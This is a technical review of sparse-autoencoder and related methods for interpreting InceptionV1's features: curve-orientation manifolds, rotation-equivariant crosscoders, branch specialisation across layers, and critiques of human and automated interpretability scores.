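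This rules out random noise, but a set of separate curve detectors would produce higher harmonics too. If the detectors all have the same response shape, the harmonics of the whole set depend only on that shape, however many detectors there are and whichever orientations they prefer. The last row of the table gives the values calculated for a response that is 1 at the preferred orientation and falls steadily to zero 45 degrees away.

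| Share of variance in each harmonic | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Raw curve response before the block | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| First harmonic plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Separate detectors, calculated | 41.6% | 30.3% | 17.5% | 7.6% |

The separate detectors come very close to the raw response. The closeness is partly luck, since a different detector width would change the percentages, but any fairly narrow detectors would produce strong second and third harmonics. The harmonics are real structure in InceptionV1's activations, and they fit one continuous concept and a family of overlapping detectors equally well.

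### One concept, or a shorter description?

The block's size makes its coverage of all orientations less surprising than it sounds. Sixteen dimensions are enough to give each of the ten curve neurons in mixed3b a direction of its own, with six left over. Neighbouring curve neurons often fire together, so putting them in one block also reduces the number of active blocks. A featurizer might therefore gather them even if the network used each of them separately. (Fel and colleagues don't say which layer they used, though the curve neurons they discuss are in the early layers.)

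SAEs are also unlikely to be the only cause of the division of orientation, because InceptionV1's own neurons divide it. Each curve neuron responds to a limited range of orientations, and the ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

The claim about neurons that respond the same way after a 180-degree rotation has a similar problem. Fel and colleagues explain this response by saying that the neurons read from the second harmonic. But if the neurons are in the layer the featurizer was trained on, their activity is part of what the featurizer describes, so they would help create the second harmonic instead of reading from it.

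How later layers use the curves would be better evidence. If a later neuron detected whether two neighbouring curves had the same orientation, whatever that orientation was, it would be using orientation as a single variable, and a block would be a natural unit for describing the computation. If later neurons instead responded to one particular curve in one place and another particular curve beside it, separate features would be closer to what the network does.

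Changing the block's value to that of a rotated curve and measuring the effect on later layers would help test whether the block matters, but not whether the network uses separate curve detectors. If it did, the change would alter all their activations at once and could have the same effect. Fel and colleagues didn't try this on InceptionV1. They did change block values in SDXL, an image generator, where different values for a "pretzel" block produced differently twisted pretzels. For InceptionV1, their evidence supports a more compact description of how curves are represented, but doesn't show whether the network uses them as one concept.

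### Features that are rotations of one another

Another approach keeps the features separate but records how they are related. Gorton trained a group crosscoder on mixed3b to do this, using 16 rotations of each photograph, 22.5 degrees apart, and the mirror image of each. "Group" is the mathematical term for a set of transformations like these, which can be combined and undone.

For each sampled position, let x₀ be the activation vector for the original photograph. Let x be the 32 vectors from all the versions, taken at the matching position and joined end to end. With 480 channels in mixed3b, x has 15,360 numbers. The encoder and decoder have the same form as in Gorton's SAEs, but the encoder receives only x₀ and the decoder has to rebuild all of x. The loss is:

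L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x₀) ‖dᵢ‖

A feature that detects a curve must also encode the predicted response of mixed3b when that curve is rotated or mirrored, because its direction dᵢ has 32 segments, one for each version of the curve.

Two curve features with different orientations should contain the same predictions in a different order. If the second curve is the first rotated by 45 degrees, shifting the segments for the rotations by two places, and those for the mirror images with them, should make the features' directions match. Gorton tries all 32 rearrangements for each pair of features and keeps the highest cosine similarity. A high similarity means one feature is probably a rotated or mirrored version of the other.

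She then used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a map, to place similar features close together. The features formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families the Circuits researchers had described in this layer. One cluster, for divots and corners, ran from angular shapes to more rounded ones. A map of ordinary SAE features from mixed3b had some order within families such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less obvious.

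The crosscoder may account for less of the difference between the two maps than it seems to. Gorton tried every rotation and reflection when comparing the crosscoder's features, but not when comparing the SAE's, so curves at different orientations were bound to look more alike in the crosscoder comparison. A fairer comparison would measure how each SAE feature responds to the rotated photographs and allow the same rotations and reflections. She describes that method in an appendix, as one she had worked on before, but gives no results. She also judged the clusters by eye, and UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

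The crosscoder's features also show each shape's symmetry. Gorton compared the 32 segments within a single feature to find rotations that leave mixed3b's response unchanged. The segments of curve detectors matched again only after a full 360 degrees, while those of the line detector f/295 also matched after 180 degrees, because a line looks the same after half a turn. At steps of 22.5 degrees, a curve therefore has 16 distinct orientations and a line has eight.

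This gives a more principled way to count concepts. A dictionary with 16 curve features and eight line features could be counted as having two families instead of 24 unrelated concepts. But the crosscoder can't show whether a family functions as one concept in the network, because separate detectors that happened to be rotated copies of one another would give the same result.

### The case for keeping separate features

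Separate features are often more convenient for studying circuits. A circle detector, for example, needs a curve facing one way at the top and a curve facing the opposite way at the bottom. If each orientation has its own feature, a researcher can look up the weight between each curve and the circle detector at each position. With a block, the connection is a list of 16 weights that have no individual meaning, because rotating the directions inside the block changes all of them without changing what the block represents. The researcher would have to work out what the weights imply for each orientation, which means splitting the block into separate orientations again.

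A narrow feature is also easier to test, because a researcher can draw the one curve it should detect and a few that it shouldn't. A 16-dimensional block could represent other concepts besides curves. Fel and colleagues tested the InceptionV1 block only on artificial curves, not on photographs, so it is hard to know whether the block is specific to curves.

The exact position of each feature deserves less weight. If 16 features divide a circle evenly, turning them all by 5 degrees leaves the average error unchanged, so two training runs could place them differently. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason SAEs trained on the same activations learn different dictionaries. On a circle the effect would be small, because each direction in one run would be within 11.25 degrees of a direction in the other, a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. The effect could be larger for manifolds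 with more dimensions.

This also affects how to interpret Gorton's "missing" curve detectors. An SAE that spreads features around a circle will put some of them in the gaps between the orientations that neurons detect, wherever those gaps are. Her result still shows that the activations distinguish those orientations, but not that InceptionV1 has a definite number of curve detectors, some of which were missing.

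*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article from Goodfire, where researchers developed block-sparse featurizers, also describes single-direction features as useful if people remember their limits. Goodfire's researchers found manifolds in a language model by training an ordinary SAE and then grouping its features, though they don't think this is the most efficient method. They grouped features by which ones fire together and which tend not to, since features for neighbouring slices of a circle overlap while those for distant slices rarely fire on the same input. In tests by Bhalla and colleagues on artificial data, groups found this way matched the true manifolds. Nobody seems to have tried this on InceptionV1, where the curve family would be a good test because researchers already know which features belong together.

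## The later layers and the parallel branches

Gorton found her new curve features by training an SAE on only one of mixed3b's four branches. If every branch had its own features, researchers could study the whole network this way with much less computation. With an expansion factor of 8, an SAE for all 480 channels of mixed3b has about 3.7 million matrix weights. An SAE for the 96 channels of the 5x5 branch has about 150,000, and separate SAEs for all four branches would have 1.1 million in total. This approach fails if a feature's direction extends across several branches, because an SAE trained on one branch then receives only part of it.

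### Do features stay in one branch?

The neurons suggest that they might, since similar neurons tend to gather in one branch. *Branch Specialization*, which is named after this tendency, gives another example besides the curve neurons of mixed3b. All nine of the mixed3a neurons that distinguish colour from black and white are in the 5x5 branch, which has an eighth of the layer's channels. The chance of this happening at random is less than 1 in 100 million.

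Voss and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in training. The 5x5 branch of mixed3b first reduces its input to 32 channels, which only that branch's 5x5 filters can read. If some of those channels happen to detect short lines, the filters that read them can easily become curve detectors, and the curve detectors then make line detection useful in more of the 32 channels.

Filter size may also affect what a branch specialises in, but it can't be the full explanation. The adjacent layers mixed3a and mixed3b have fairly similar neurons, yet the 5x5 branch specialises in colour in one and curves in the other.

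In an early version of her paper, Gorton assumed that features would probably be confined to the branch with the most suitable filter size. In a September 2024 revision, she reported training an SAE on all of mixed3b and finding features spread across branches. Even the features most concentrated in the 5x5 branch, which included curve detectors, had only about 80% of their weight there. This is called cross-branch superposition, and studying neurons could not have revealed it, because each neuron belongs to only one branch.

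A small example shows what an SAE trained on a single branch can miss. Suppose cat ears and leaf tips produce these activations in three neurons:

| | Neuron in the 5x5 branch | First neuron in the 3x3 branch | Second neuron in the 3x3 branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat ear | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Leaf tip | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

An SAE trained on all three neurons can learn a separate feature for each of the two cases. An SAE trained on the 5x5 branch receives 0.6 in both cases, so it can learn only one feature, which will look polysemantic however long it trains. It also receives a weaker signal, since only 36% of each vector's squared length is in that branch. With an L1 penalty, a weak signal may not make a feature fire.

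Gorton's curve features probably avoid this problem because most of their weight is in the branch she used. It is less certain that her boundary and fur features do. The 5x5 branch contains a disproportionate share of the layer's boundary and fur neurons, but not all of them, so an SAE trained on the whole layer might separate those features differently.

The spread may also be partly noise. If a feature has 20% of its squared length outside the 5x5 branch, that share could come from one or two large weights or from 384 tiny ones of about 0.02 each. Tiny weights could be left over from imperfect training, or they could belong to neurons that often fire alongside curves without helping to represent them. Training several SAEs and keeping only the weights that recur would help distinguish these cases.

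### What share would be expected by chance?

A figure such as 80% needs a baseline. Take a direction of length 1 that points at random in a layer with n channels. A branch with b of those channels will on average hold b/n of the direction's squared length, or squared norm. If we measure the norm instead, the branch's share is about √(b/n), which is always larger. The widths published by Szegedy and colleagues give these chance levels:

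| Branch | Channels | Share of squared norm | Share of norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b, 5x5 | 96 of 480 | 20% | 45% |
| mixed4a, 5x5 | 48 of 512 | 9% | 31% |
| mixed4b and mixed4c, 5x5 | 64 of 512 | 12.5% | 35% |
| mixed4d, 5x5 | 64 of 528 | 12% | 35% |
| mixed4d, 1x1 | 112 of 528 | 21% | 46% |
| mixed4e, 5x5 | 128 of 832 | 15% | 39% |
| mixed5b, 5x5 | 128 of 1,024 | 12.5% | 35% |

Shares of the norm are easy to misread because they don't add up to 100%. In mixed4c, the four branches would have 50%, 71%, 35% and 35% of a random direction's norm, a total of 191%. A branch with 60% of a feature's norm has only 36% of the squared norm, and the other branches together have the remaining 64%.

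Gorton plots a share of the norm but doesn't say whether she squared it. Her most concentrated features reach 80%, well above the chance level of 45% without squaring or 20% with it.

She also excluded negative weights, which changes the baseline. A negative weight means the feature lowers a neuron's reconstructed activation. Suppose the 5x5 branch has 40% of a feature's squared norm, all in positive weights, while the other branches have 10% in positive weights and 50% in negative ones. Excluding the negative weights raises the 5x5 branch's share from 40% to 80%. If negative weights are equally common in every branch, the average share of a random direction stays at 20%, although individual directions vary more. If they are more common in some branches, the average changes too. The best baseline would be the average share for all features in the same SAE, calculated the same way.

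The ranking of the features is more reliable than the percentages, because squaring the shares doesn't change their order. That curve detectors are among the most concentrated features is therefore good evidence that the 5x5 branch specialises in curves, even though they aren't entirely within it.

### Features in mixed4a to mixed5b

Bozoukov accepted Gorton's correction and trained on whole layers. His paper, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, appeared at a workshop of the 2025 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. He looked for features concentrated in one branch and described what they had in common:

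| Layer | Branch | Kind of feature |
|---|---|---|
| mixed4a | 5x5 | complex geometric shapes |
| mixed4b | 5x5 | animals in a particular pose or part of the picture |
| mixed4c | 5x5 | a mixture of poses, positions and general animal features |
| mixed4d | 5x5 | animal parts and particular kinds of animal, especially dogs |
| mixed4d | 1x1 | colours |
| mixed4e | 5x5 | particular kinds of animal |

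The first row agrees with Voss and colleagues, who looked at neurons and thought this branch specialised in complex shapes and 3D geometry. They had no full classification of the layer to check this against. Colour also makes sense in a 1x1 branch, since it can be read at a single position.

Bozoukov reports that one mixed4c feature has "around 40% of its total norm" in the 5x5 branch, but he doesn't define the measure. If he means the norm itself, the chance level is 35%, and the feature has only 16% of its squared norm in that branch. About one random direction in 20 would score at least as high, so a dictionary of 8,192 random directions would contain more than 400 such directions. If he means the squared norm, the chance level is 12.5%, and the feature is about three times above it.

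He writes that the feature's largest contribution comes from neurons in the 5x5 branch, which gives some support to the more favourable reading. With four branches, the largest share of the squared norm must be at least 25%, so a branch with 16% can't be the largest. But he may only mean that the single neuron with the largest weight is in that branch.

The shares reported for the animal-part features in mixed4d are ambiguous in the same way. Bozoukov finds that the 5x5 branch's share of each feature is mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and concludes that the branch's neurons represent a majority of the animal features. If these are shares of the squared norm, they are three to five times the chance level. If they are shares of the norm, they correspond to between 16% and 36% of the squared norm, which is still above chance but leaves most of each feature in other branches.

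Even on the favourable reading, a single feature isn't convincing evidence of specialisation, because SAE features may depend on far fewer neurons than random directions do. If a feature had equal weights on ten of mixed4c's 512 neurons, there would be about a 3% chance that four or more of them were in the 5x5 branch. In a dictionary of 8,192 such features, more than 200 would have at least 40% of their squared norm in that branch without any specialisation.

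Differences in activation strength can also look like specialisation. Suppose the 64 neurons in mixed4c's 5x5 branch typically fire twice as strongly as the layer's other 448, and SAE features have weights twice as large on those 64 neurons. The branch would then account for 36% of an average feature's squared norm, and the norm of its weights would be 60% of the feature's norm, whatever the features detect.

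Comparing different kinds of feature within the same branch would avoid most of these problems. If animal features had 50% of their weight in the 5x5 branch and colour features had 15%, the difference would be informative regardless of which norm Bozoukov used or how strongly the neurons fire. The comparison would need a large sample of features, labelled by someone who couldn't see their branch shares. Bozoukov says he doesn't provide a full classification, and his main illustration of specialisation shows five examples from SAEs with about 46,000 features in total.

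It would also help to know how common animal features are in the other branches. Bozoukov's sampling may favour animals, and if most features in the whole layer concern animals, most in the 5x5 branch will too.

Less is published about mixed5b, the last layer before the classifier. Gorton took a first look at it and mixed4e in the appendix to her revised paper. Her 2024 blog post, *Interpretable features and circuits in InceptionV1's mixed5b*, is subtitled "a preliminary exploration". According to Bozoukov, she found interpretable features where the neurons were polysemantic, and a circuit linking mixed5a to mixed5b. Interpretable features in mixed5b would be an impressive result, because most visualisations of its neurons make little sense.

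### Does specialisation carry over from layer to layer?

Bozoukov also claims that branches of the same size specialise in similar things across layers, and that their features progress from animals in particular positions to general animal parts and then to particular animals. His evidence is a circuit linking features in the 5x5 branches of mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d, along with UMAP plots of the feature directions in mixed4b and mixed4c. In both plots, the animal features form a ring around the others.

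The rings are weak evidence, because the overall shape of a UMAP plot can depend on its settings. Two layers could both produce rings even if none of their features correspond. The mixed4c plot also has a cluster near the top, while the mixed4b plot is more even.

The network's design gives another reason for doubt. Bozoukov extends the feedback loop proposed by Voss and colleagues from the two halves of one branch to the branches of successive layers. The loop makes sense within a branch because the second half receives only the first half's output. Between layers, though, InceptionV1 joins the outputs of all four branches. All four branches of mixed4c therefore receive all 512 channels of mixed4b, so the 5x5 branch has no special access to the 5x5 branch before it.

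Training could still make the connections between 5x5 branches unusually strong. One could test this by comparing the weights from mixed4b's 5x5 neurons into each of mixed4c's four branches, allowing for how strongly the neurons fire. A single circuit chosen as an example can't show that such connections are typical.

Neurons that separate colour from black and white are concentrated in the 5x5 branch of mixed3a, while Bozoukov finds colour features in the 1x1 branch of mixed4d. Filter size therefore doesn't determine what a branch specialises in across the whole network. This doesn't refute Bozoukov's claim, which is about mixed4a to mixed4e.

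The labels don't show a progression towards more specific animals very clearly, though one is plausible because the network's final outputs include dog breeds. In one place, Bozoukov describes the mixed4c feature in his circuit as detecting animals near the bottom of the image, and in another as detecting animal faces. Two of the mixed4d features it leads to detect dog legs, which are body parts rather than kinds of animal.

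### Checking a late feature

Late features are harder to test than curve features because no one can draw "dog with fluffy white fur" and vary it as cleanly as an artificial curve. A late feature can also depend on much more of the image. The filter sizes and strides given by Szegedy and colleagues imply that the patch influencing one position is at most 91 pixels wide in mixed3b and 235 pixels wide in mixed4b, which is wider than the 224-pixel image.

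Feature visualisation is also less useful here. Bozoukov calls the images for the mixed4 layers very abstract and uses dataset examples to interpret them. He says the two usually agree, but someone who has just seen photographs of dogs is more likely to see a dog in an abstract image, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A fairer test would be to have people who don't know a feature's label choose which of several sets of photographs matches its visualisation.

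Researchers could test some of the proposed features more directly. If a feature detects animals on the left side of the picture, it should stop firing when the same animal is moved to the right. If it still fires, its label is wrong. To check whether a feature responds more strongly to animals facing left, they could mirror the photograph.

Dog features are easy to misidentify. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, which is more than half of its mammal classes. A feature that responded equally to all mammals would therefore have dogs in about half of its dataset examples, and someone looking at a few of them could easily label it a dog feature. Breeds are also often photographed against typical backgrounds, so a feature whose examples all show huskies might be detecting snow.

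ImageNet's class labels allow a check that isn't possible for curves. A researcher can run a supposed husky feature over new photographs and calculate how much of its activation comes from huskies, from similar breeds and from everything else. This requires no judgement about individual pictures, but it can't show whether the feature responds to the husky or to the snow behind it.

An SAE trained on a CLIP image transformer provides some indirect evidence about breeds. In a post on the forum LessWrong, hugofry reported that the photographs that most strongly activated its dog features had a much higher "label entropy" than those for other features. Label entropy measures how evenly a set of photographs is spread over classes. It is zero if they all show one breed, and rises as more breeds appear. The SAE's features thus seemed to separate breeds poorly.

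This may not hold for InceptionV1. CLIP learned from captions, which often use "dog" rather than the breed name, whereas InceptionV1 was trained to tell breeds apart, so separate breed features would be more useful to it. High label entropy isn't necessarily a fault, since a good general dog feature should respond to many breeds.

Altering photographs can help show whether a feature responds to an object or to its background. Sharma tested some features from the last stage of the aircraft classifier by blurring patches of the image. For a husky feature, one could blur the dog, then the snow, and see which lowers the activation more. But blurring also removes fine texture, so a large drop might mean only that the feature responds to fur.

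Researchers can also check the label of a mixed5b feature against its effect on the class scores, because little computation follows that layer. InceptionV1 averages each channel over the 7 by 7 grid, then calculates each class's score as a weighted sum of the averages. A feature's contribution to the reconstructed score is therefore its average activation multiplied by the inner product of its direction with the weights for that class. If a feature has an average activation of 2 and its inner product with the husky weights is 0.5, it adds 1 to the husky score. If a feature labeled "husky" adds just as much to the poodle score, the label is probably wrong.

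## Whether the features are easier to interpret than neurons

Showing that SAE features are generally easier to understand than neurons requires scoring both the same way, ideally based on judgments from people who don't know which of the two they are looking at. Even a well-tested label for one feature isn't enough, and neither are Gorton's examples, since she chose them herself.

### Guessing which photograph activates a neuron

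Borowski and others published a suitable test in 2021. A participant sees nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine from the opposite end of its range. The participant then sees two new photographs, one from each end, and picks the one that activates the neuron more. Guessing gives the right answer half the time. Participants don't have to name what the neuron detects, so the result doesn't depend on the wording of a label.

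Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used this test to compare nine image networks, including InceptionV1 (under its original name, GoogLeNet). They chose 767 neurons at random, averaged each neuron's activation over the whole grid, and had about 30 people judge each one.

With photographs as the reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, the score they would get if they knew the answer 60% of the time and guessed the rest. None of the other networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. ConvNeXt, which has 13 times as many parameters, and an image transformer both scored lower, though most differences between networks weren't statistically significant.

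In every network where the researchers tried both kinds of reference image, people predicted a neuron's response to photographs better from other photographs than from feature visualisations. Gorton relies partly on visualisations.

The neurons can score 80% without being monosemantic, because the test measures whether people can predict a neuron's response, and a mixture of two familiar subjects can be quite predictable. For example, the reference images for mixed4e/n/55, the neuron for cats and cars, might show five cats and four cars. A participant who then has to choose between a car and a bowl of fruit will correctly pick the car.

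The test also covers only the extremes of a neuron's range. Zimmermann and colleagues made it harder by asking people to judge less extreme photographs, using neurons from ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it. Accuracy fell sharply even for photographs at the 99th percentile of activation, and it fell almost to chance when the reference images were feature visualisations. If SAE features have an advantage over neurons, this middle range seems the most likely place to find it, because people do so badly with neurons there.

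The researchers found no meaningful relation between how rarely a neuron fired and how well people could predict it. The relation could be different for SAE features, which usually fire much more rarely than neurons. They might score well simply because a feature that fires rarely responds to something specific.

Tests with human participants are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000. At the same price per feature, testing every feature in Bozoukov's five SAEs would cost about $165,000. Several researchers have therefore tried to replace the participants with software.

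### An early comparison on ResNet50

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared neurons with SAE features on a convolutional network before Gorton's work on InceptionV1. They used a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. They chose an early layer with 256 neurons and averaged each neuron's activation over the grid, so each of the 50,000 training images gave one vector of 256 numbers. They then looked for more interpretable directions in these vectors with five methods:

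- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most.
- Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rebuilds each vector as a sum of parts, without using negative numbers.
- K-means sorts the vectors into K groups of similar vectors and takes the average of each group, called its centroid, as a direction.
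- The SAE had an L1 penalty, and the researchers trained it with several dictionary sizes and penalty weights.

Every neuron and direction was given an "interpretability index", which is the average similarity between pairs of the five images that activate it most strongly. The main similarity measure was LPIPS, which runs both images through another convolutional network and compares the activations using learned weights.

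The SAE's directions scored higher than the neurons, but K-means scored highest, with a mean of −0.0159 compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE. The units are arbitrary, and a score closer to zero means the images are more alike. The paper shows the neurons' scores in a box plot without stating their mean, so we can't calculate from these two means how much either method improved on the neurons.

Changing the number of clusters from 128 to 256 or 512 made no difference to the K-means scores. The researchers also divided the neurons into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half and ran K-means on each, and the clusters from the two halves scored about equally well. This suggests that the less interpretable neurons still carry a lot of structured information, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

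### Does the index favour clustering?

The index probably favors k-means. K-means groups images with similar activation vectors, and the index gives higher scores to directions whose top images resemble one another. LPIPS measures that resemblance from the activations of a convolutional network, so images with similar vectors in ResNet50's early layer will often be similar by LPIPS too.

How the researchers choose the top images also affects how uniform the set is. Suppose three images have the activation vectors (10, 0), (10, 6) and (10, −6). All three have the same inner product with the direction (1, 0), so they activate it equally, although the last two are 12 units apart. If the researchers instead rank images by their distance from a centroid at (10, 0), the first image ranks highest and the other two may not make the top five. Images close to one point are also close to each other,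 so ranking by distance almost guarantees a more uniform set.

Klindt and colleagues define activation as an inner product in their main method but use distance from the centroid in two later analyses. If they also used distance for the main comparison, K-means had an advantage unrelated to what the network represents. Using inner products would reduce that advantage but might not remove it, since a centroid points towards a region where many similar images lie.

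More fundamentally, because the index rewards similar images, it can give a good feature a low score. The five top images for a snout feature, for example, could differ in almost everything except the snout. A cluster of brown dogs on green grass would score much better, although it mixes several properties that an SAE is supposed to separate.

The training data may have put the SAE at a further disadvantage. An SAE works best when each vector contains only a few features, but averaging over the grid combines everything in the photograph. Gorton and Bozoukov trained on single positions, where fewer things are present, so their SAEs might compare better with K-means.

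The researchers also automated the two-image test. The software picked whichever new image was more similar to the neuron's or cluster's top images, judged by colour, LPIPS or class label. K-means clusters beat neurons on all three measures, including when the images came from the middle of the activation range. The gain was largest for colour and smallest for class labels. This test is better evidence than the index alone because it isn't limited to the top five images, but it compares neurons with clusters, not with SAE features.

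An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar gap between neurons and clusters. A network with random weights hasn't learned any features that it could store in superposition, but its activations still reflect regularities in the photographs, such as colour, which clustering can pick out. Colour predicted the directions' responses best before training, and class labels mattered more afterwards.

Klindt and colleagues found the same advantage for clusters in recordings from monkeys' brains and in human brain scans, which they take as a sign that brains may use superposition too. But if clusters beat single units in a trained network, an untrained network and brain data, the method of comparison could account for at least part of the result.

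The index is also only a rough substitute for human judgement. When the researchers used LPIPS to predict people's choices in the two-image test for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the highest AUC was 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), in the early layers. That may be enough to compare the averages of large groups, but not to trust a small difference between two methods.

### A better automated score

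Klindt later developed a more accurate score, the machine interpretability score, with Zimmermann and Brendel. Their 2024 paper, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaces the participants in the two-image test with DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned to human judgements.

Let q₊ be the new photograph that activates the neuron strongly and q₋ the one that doesn't. For each, the software calculates its average similarity to the strongly activating reference images and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. This gives two differences, Δ₊ and Δ₋. The estimated chance of a correct choice is:

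p = σ((Δ₊ − Δ₋) / 0.16)

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose q₊ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong images and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q₋ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ₊ is 0.3, Δ₋ is −0.1, and p is σ(2.5), or about 0.92. The final score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs. (The paper's formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing. But similarities can't exceed 1 in size, so p could then never rise above 0.66, and the paper reports scores of 0.99.)

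This score predicts human results well. For neurons people had already judged, its correlation with their accuracy was 0.80, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by random variation in people's answers. The researchers also used it to choose the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested neurons in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. New participants did much better on the easy neurons than on randomly chosen ones, and much worse on the hard ones.

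Software made it possible to score the interpretability of neurons in 835 networks. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) had the highest. By this measure, SAE features have less room to improve on the average neuron in InceptionV1 than in any of the other networks.

The paper also reports an exploratory comparison, which found "no systematic difference" in interpretability between the original layer of a vision model and the features of two kinds of SAE, one of them the kind Bricken and colleagues used. This weakens the earlier result on ResNet50, because the newer score agrees with human judgments much better than LPIPS did.

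However, this isn't strong evidence that SAEs fail, because the machine score normally uses the most extreme photographs, on which neurons already do well. An SAE could separate the confusing middle of a neuron's range into clean features without changing the score much. Like the human test, the score can also fail to detect that a neuron is polysemantic, so splitting the cat and car neuron into two features might not improve it at all.

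A high interpretability score doesn't always mean a more useful description. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suspect the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colour, and later replaces them with complex ones that people find harder to understand. An SAE that described a layer mostly by colour might therefore score well while leaving out what the classifier depends on.

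### When scores disagree

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether different interpretability scores agree. They trained SAEs on three image transformers (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP), so their figures are only indirect evidence about InceptionV1. But researchers could apply the same scores to a convolutional network and would run into some of the same problems.

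One of their scores adapts a method from language models, in which a feature counts as interpretable if a description of it predicts when it fires:

1. A captioning model describes each square of a 4 by 4 grid laid over a photograph.
2. A language model receives the captions and the feature's activations for five photographs that activate it strongly, and writes a one-sentence explanation.
3. The language model then receives this explanation and the captions for ten other photographs, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random. It predicts the activation in each square.
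4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Unlike the two-image test, this "autointerpretability score" requires an explicit explanation and checks where in the photograph the feature fires. But a caption would probably mention water and almost certainly not a curve facing 72 degrees, so the method seems poorly suited to InceptionV1's early layers.

The researchers checked the score against people, who explained two features and predicted their activations in the same way as the language model. Sixteen participants gave usable answers. For 14 photographs, the correlation between people's scores and the language model's was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Both features came from the same SAE and had easy subjects, tree branches and water. The study supports the score in simple cases, but two features are too few to validate it for a whole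 dictionary.

The other important score, the monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measures the similarity between photographs that activate the same feature. Chiaburu and colleagues calculated both scores for 27 SAEs and found no correlation between them. Neither score correlated strongly with reconstruction quality, sparsity or the similarity of the dictionary's directions.

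The table averages their results for each kind of SAE over the three transformers and three collections of photographs. Matching pursuit chooses features one at a time, each time picking the one that best explains the remaining error.

| Kind of SAE | Features active on a patch | Monosemanticity score | Autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | about 6,100 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
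| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The matching pursuit SAEs come last on one score and first on the other. At least part of this disagreement comes from the formula for the monosemanticity score. For n photographs, with aᵢ as the feature's activation on photograph i (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) and sᵢⱼ as the similarity between photographs i and j, the paper gives it as:

MS = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1))

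The formula sums over all pairs of different photographs and divides by the number of pairs, even if the feature does not fire on most of them. In a set of 1,000 photographs, a perfect feature that fires at full strength on only ten nearly identical ones has a sum of 90 and a score of 0.00009. If the average similarity between pairs in the whole set is 0.1, a useless feature that fires at full strength on every photograph scores 0.1, over a thousand times higher.

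Dividing by the total weight, Σ aᵢaⱼ, would fix this and give the perfect feature a score of 1. Without that correction, the score tends to fall as features become sparser. For every combination of transformer and photograph collection, the L1 SAEs scored highest and the matching pursuit SAEs lowest, matching the order of their numbers of active features. Chiaburu and colleagues sensibly conclude that no single score is enough, but their figures don't show that two sound measures of interpretability give such conflicting results.

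The L1 SAEs were also unusual in using about 6,100 features at once to describe a patch that the transformers represent with 384 or 768 numbers. With so many features active, there is little reason to expect each one to have a clear meaning. Bozoukov's SAEs, by comparison, use 32 features to describe at least 512 numbers.

The same problem affects the paper's comparison between SAE features and the individual values in DINOv2's activation vectors, which are the closest equivalent of neurons. At the final layer, L1 features had an autointerpretability score of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the original values. The original values had a higher monosemanticity score, 0.060 compared with 0.050, but this may again reflect how often those values are active. The comparison at earlier layers is less reliable, because the autointerpretability score was undefined for most of the original values selected.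 At layer 2, the researchers had to exclude 181 of at most 200 values.

This is some evidence that SAE features are easier to explain than single values in a transformer, even with a poorly suited SAE. The advantage is modest and was measured on one transformer and a collection of bird photographs.

Scores can also disagree because "interpretable" covers several properties. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures four of them separately. "Clarity" is how easily people can see what a set of example images has in common, and "polysemanticity" is whether the examples contain several distinct subjects. The other two are the similarity between concepts and the redundancy within a set of them. Feature splitting could make a dictionary highly redundant even if every feature in it were perfectly clear.

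Researchers can avoid similarity scores by comparing features with labels people have already attached to photographs. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, Klotz and others (2026) evaluated SAEs against annotated concepts in bird photographs and everyday scenes. This is like the class-label check for a husky feature, but annotations can also cover parts of an object, such as a red wing. However, a feature may detect something real that nobody labelled, which would be common in InceptionV1's early layers.

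### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would compare equal numbers of neurons and features from the same layer of the same network. The 5x5 branch of mixed3b has 96 neurons, while Gorton's SAE for it has 768 features. Even if neurons and features were equally interpretable on average, the ten best features would look better than the ten best neurons, because ten is the top 1.3% of the features but the top 10% of the neurons.

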